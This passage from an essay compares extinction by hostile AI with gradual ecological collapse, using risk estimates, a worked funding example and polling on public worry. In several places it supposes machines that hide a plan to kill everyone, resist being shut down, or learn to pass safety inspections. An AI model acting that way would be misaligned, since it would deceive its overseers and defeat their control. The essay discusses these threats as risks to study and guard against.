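The first requirement may be too strict, because the machines in case 2 take the farmland without wanting to cause extinction. Vermeer says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, but those scenarios involve nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases, not a gradual loss of land to machines.

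The machines' aims also affect whether we could bargain with them. Machines that want farmland for their computers might accept a desert instead, but those that want humans gone would have little reason to accept anything less unless we could threaten them. We can't bargain with a drought or switch it off, though switching off the machines might also be hard. Sienicki and Sienicki write that the system may run in many places at once, that people may have come to depend on it, and that they may not detect the problem in time.

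### Warning, reversal and recovery

| | Extermination by machines | Gradual collapse |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Signs during development, but perhaps none before the attack | Decades, though some changes may be sudden |
| **Stopping it once it has begun** | Possible if people notice in time and can shut the machines down | Possible in part, until ecosystems pass a threshold |
| **Chance of recovery** | None if the machines find everyone | Fairly good if enough people survive, but lower on damaged land |
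| **Main tools** | Limits on development, tests, restricted access, monitoring | Emission cuts, care of soil and water, food reserves, adaptation |

A long warning helps only if people use it. In 1988 a conference in Toronto warned that climate change might eventually do more harm than anything except a global nuclear war. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Climate Endgame* that emissions were still rising more than thirty years later. They suggest a "tail risk treaty", under which governments would agree in advance to stronger measures that take effect when early signs of abrupt change appear. This could help with a slow danger, because politicians often find it easier to promise a sacrifice for later than to make one now.

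The best warnings about AI may come while companies are still developing and testing the systems, as in the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. A machine that planned to kill everyone would have good reason to hide the plan. If it kept the plan hidden, people might learn of the attack only when it began, and they would then have weeks to respond.

Both dangers are easier to reverse early. A company can withdraw a dangerous model, as OpenAI did for a time with its long-task model, but this gets harder once hospitals and power grids rely on the model. A government can cut emissions, but Kemp and colleagues warn that by the time it does, warming may have set off further warming. For example, thawing permafrost releases methane and carbon dioxide, which laws can't stop. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight could cool the planet in an emergency, but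 temperatures would rise abruptly if the spraying suddenly stopped.

Recovery makes the biggest difference to how we should prepare. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a catastrophe, p, from the chance that humanity avoids a permanent loss if the catastrophe happens, Q. The chance of both the catastrophe and a permanent loss is then

p × (1 − Q)

People can lower this figure by reducing p, the likelihood of the catastrophe, or by raising Q, their chances afterwards. In a slow collapse, food reserves and seed stores can raise Q substantially. If machines would hunt down every survivor, Q is close to zero however much grain people have stored, so nearly all the work has to go into lowering p.

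The two dangers also affect each other, so someone who fears only extermination by machines still has some reason to care about gradual collapse. Kemp and colleagues use the term "latent risk" for damage that a stable society could manage but that becomes dire during recovery from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. Exhausted soil would similarly make it harder to recover from an attack by machines that failed to kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues in *Extinction of the human species* (2025) that a civilization that avoids disasters such as pandemics and environmental breakdown will have more resources and be better organized to face any threat of extinction.

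### Tools for each danger

Some safeguards work even if we don't know a machine's goals. If an AI system can read a hospital's database but not change it, it can't delete the records directly, whether it is hostile or just making a mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki also recommend testing systems for dangerous abilities, requiring several layers of authorization, and monitoring what the systems do. They accept that tests can't catch everything, especially when a system works under conditions the testers didn't try.

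Limits on development go further, because a system that nobody has built can't look for gaps in its safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require every relevant government and company to coordinate. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

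Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its likely benefits and an AI catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety. The first three measures would also help if the attacker were a government or a cult. But they protect against known weapons, and an adversary that can adapt may find another.

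Partial measures help more against gradual collapse than against deliberate extermination. If a country halves the rate at which it loses soil, the soil lasts about twice as long, and erosion doesn't speed up elsewhere in response. Food reserves then give the country time to change crops or move people. Reserves would also give people time during an extermination by machines, but the machines might destroy the stored food.

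### How likely is each ending?

Most of the estimates are for AI. The table lists some of the newest, and a 2023 survey that researchers still use for comparison. The survey and Harvard figures are from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). CBS News reported the third estimate in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), and the ten-year limit on that estimate is from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The next two are from Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and the last is from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

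| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, in 2023 | AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | Almost the same question | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| A safety researcher at Anthropic, September 2026 | AI kills everyone within ten years | More than 10% |
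| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Human extinction, with no date given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI, as reported in September 2026 | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| 241 language models from 33 developers, November 2026 | The same question as the AI researchers | Median 10% |

These people were not all answering the same question. A future in which everyone lives comfortably under the permanent control of machines would count in the 2023 survey, but it isn't extinction. The period each estimate covers also matters. Someone who saw a 10 per cent risk in every decade would put the risk by 2100 at about 54 per cent, so a ten-year figure can sound much less alarming than the same belief stated for the century.

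The estimates also depend on who answers. People who go to an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, and a company's employees are more likely to make the news if they are alarmed. The language models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did, with the middle 90 per cent falling between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. But the models were trained on much of the same human writing, so we shouldn't treat their answers as 241 independent opinions.

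Older risk estimates are now mainly of historical interest. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six, and the chance of one from AI at one in ten. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median expert gave extinction by 2100 a 6 per cent chance and the median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave it 1 per cent. For extinction by AI alone, Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, reports medians of 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

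The newest official probability for a collapse comes from the UK government, which estimated in 2026 that some ecosystems have a 40 to just under 50 per cent chance of starting to fail from 2030. That would only be the start of a collapse, and many more things would have to go wrong before the world's governments fell. Kemp and colleagues say that nobody can objectively assign probabilities to the worst outcomes of climate change, because we know too little about how one kind of damage leads to the next.

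Kemp and colleagues report that in 2022 the world was heading for a rise of between 2.1 and 3.9 degrees by 2100. They also give an 18 per cent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5 degrees. If emissions and population are fairly high, about 2 billion people would live in extremely hot places by 2070, compared with 30 million today. They think such warming could plausibly contribute to a worldwide collapse, and that researchers have neglected this possibility.

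In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that researchers should study catastrophic climate scenarios, but thought that scientists and the public already gave them too much emphasis. In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) maintained that the risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

Even if collapse is likely, it might be very unlikely to kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill judge the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low. ÓhÉigeartaigh also finds it implausible that soil erosion, pollution or deforestation would directly cause extinction, though they could leave civilization much weaker. So even if collapse is the more likely disaster, extermination by machines may be the more likely cause of human extinction.

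### Two projects

Suppose a government can afford only one of two equally expensive projects. Project A is a system of AI inspections that cuts the chance of extermination from 5.0 to 4.9 per cent. Project B protects soil and water and cuts the chance of collapse from 20 to 19 per cent. A collapse kills 4 billion people on average, and 5 per cent of collapses end in human extinction. These figures are invented for illustration.

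| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut in the chance of the disaster** | 0.1 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| **Average deaths if it happens** | 8 billion | 4 billion |
| **Expected present lives saved** | 8 million | 40 million |
| **Cut in the chance of extinction** | 0.1 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |

Project B saves five times as many present lives, while Project A prevents twice as much extinction risk. Someone who holds the equivalence view, and so counts only suffering and early deaths, should choose B unless the suffering in an extermination is far worse. On the further-loss view, the choice depends on how many people would otherwise live in the future. With Sagan's figure of 500 trillion, Project A saves an expected 500 billion future lives and Project B saves 250 billion. Project A is the better choice on this view if the number of future people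 would exceed 64 billion, which is eight times the number alive today and far below Sagan's figure.

If we count only present lives, the wrongness of the killing justifies choosing Project A only if w, the weight on a wrongful death, is more than 5. A rescue pilot who applied that weight would save ten people from a sabotaged boat rather than almost fifty stranded on the rocks. Even someone who exaggerated deliberate harm by a factor of 1.86, as participants in the river study did, would still choose Project B.

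The threshold rises if the deaths in a collapse are wrongful too. If a death from recklessness counts as 1.2, w has to be more than 6. If a reckless death counts as 1 but there is only a 50 per cent chance that the machines are moral agents, w has to be more than 9.

The probabilities matter far more. Project A's inspections are expected to remove a fiftieth of the risk of extermination. If that risk were 25 per cent, they would save an expected 40 million people, the same number as Project B. At Irving's 50 per cent, Project A would save 80 million and do better than Project B on both lives saved and extinction risk. But Project B would prevent as much extinction risk as Project A if 10 per cent of collapses ended in extinction. People who agree about ethics may therefore disagree about which project to fund because they estimate these probabilities differently.

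A third project could use seed stores and refuges to help people recover from a collapse. If these reduced the share of collapses that end in extinction from 5 to 4.5 per cent, they would cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, as much as Project A, without making a collapse any less likely.

In practice, no one could measure an improvement from 5.0 to 4.9 per cent. Ord meant his estimates to show only the right order of magnitude, and critics think some are too high. A government would have to judge the inspections by what it could observe, such as how many dangerous abilities they uncover before release. It would also have to ask whether the machines could learn to pass the inspections.

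### Do films make us worry about the wrong danger?

When the numbers are this uncertain, governments may work on whatever people worry about most. Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* that this favours AI for a bad reason, which is that the threat is charismatic. They borrow the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who applied it to people treated as having exceptional or superhuman powers. Conservationists also speak of charismatic species, because the public cares much more about the Siberian tiger than about the sandy blind mole-rat. Agar and Vilaça's example of a charismatic threat is Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. Climate change is more like the mole-rat, because to people in rich countries it seems to consist mostly of bad weather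 and bumpy flights.

Films can make people worry more about a danger without giving them evidence about it. Agar and Vilaça call this an extrinsic cause of worry. Their example of an intrinsic cause is a scientific report that climate damage is growing faster than expected. They combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one thing leaves less worry for others. If both ideas are right, the *Terminator* films make people worry less about climate change.

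They suggest "imagination insurance", which means asking many different people to think of ways humanity could end before deciding which deserve attention. Agar had seen people in Tonga discuss their future in a way entirely unfamiliar to him, and wondered what dangers they might think of that Hollywood had missed.

Agar and Vilaça don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they can't show that people worry about it too much. They show only that some of the worry may come from a poor source. They also accept that ChatGPT's abilities were an intrinsic reason to worry a little more. More such reasons have appeared since the article came out in March 2025, including the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026.

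### What the polls show

Fear of AI does not seem to have crowded out concern about the climate in Britain in 2024. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 adults to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years. They estimated that 58 per cent of the British public would name climate change, 42 per cent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 per cent pandemics and only 9 per cent AI.

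People may think of AI more readily when they see it on a list. In a 2023 YouGov poll that let people choose up to three causes from a list, 17 per cent chose AI or robots and 38 per cent chose climate change. The lower figure for climate change may only mean that people chose fewer answers. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people hadn't thought of AI until they saw it, or worried about looking silly if they wrote it down.

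These polls count against the claim that AI has displaced climate change in people's minds, but they don't show that people worry about each danger the right amount. If the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low, the British public may have been naming the wrong threat most often, the opposite of what Agar and Vilaça complain about. Agar and Vilaça could reply that climate change still deserves more worry because of the harm it can do without causing extinction.

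American polls since then show widespread fear of AI. SmarterArticles reports that in October 2025, 53 per cent of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In September 2026, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that it could, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But these respondents rated how likely one danger was, while those in the British polls picked the most likely causes. Someone could think AI fairly likely to destroy humanity and still put climate change first. The latest poll also followed warnings from people in the AI industry, and warnings from those who build these systems are better evidence than films.

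Fear of AI doesn't necessarily lead people to act, and a threat that draws cinema audiences may not get them to write to their representatives. In the 2025 poll, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They say that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern more.

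### Is worry finite?

In the passage that Agar and Vilaça quote, Elke Weber's explanation is that attention is "small and very finite". Attention and worry may behave differently. Sisco and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, studied both during the Covid-19 pandemic. As people gave more attention to the virus, they gave less to climate change, but they didn't worry less about climate change. People who became more worried about the virus tended to become more worried about the climate too.

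The closest experiment on AI tested whether stories about extinction distract people from AI's current harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three studies. Some read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its current harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

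In the first study, the extinction stories raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised people's belief that it could cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

One contrary result came from the second study, where people who had read the extinction stories expected AI's immediate harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the third study, which had 4,800 participants.

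The experiment doesn't directly test Agar and Vilaça's claim, because it included no questions about climate change. Reading five headlines is also very different from growing up with the *Terminator* films. But if extinction stories don't reduce concern about AI's other harms, it is less plausible that they reduce concern about failing crops.

Governments could still neglect one danger for another, even if voters can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the experiment leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little sign that policymakers have neglected AI's present harms since they began to discuss extinction, and in some cases their attention to those harms has grown. That is encouraging, but it may not hold for choices between AI and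 other dangers. The same ministry may write rules on biased software and superintelligence, and passing one set may make it easier to pass the other, whereas a flood barrier and an AI inspectorate compete for money.
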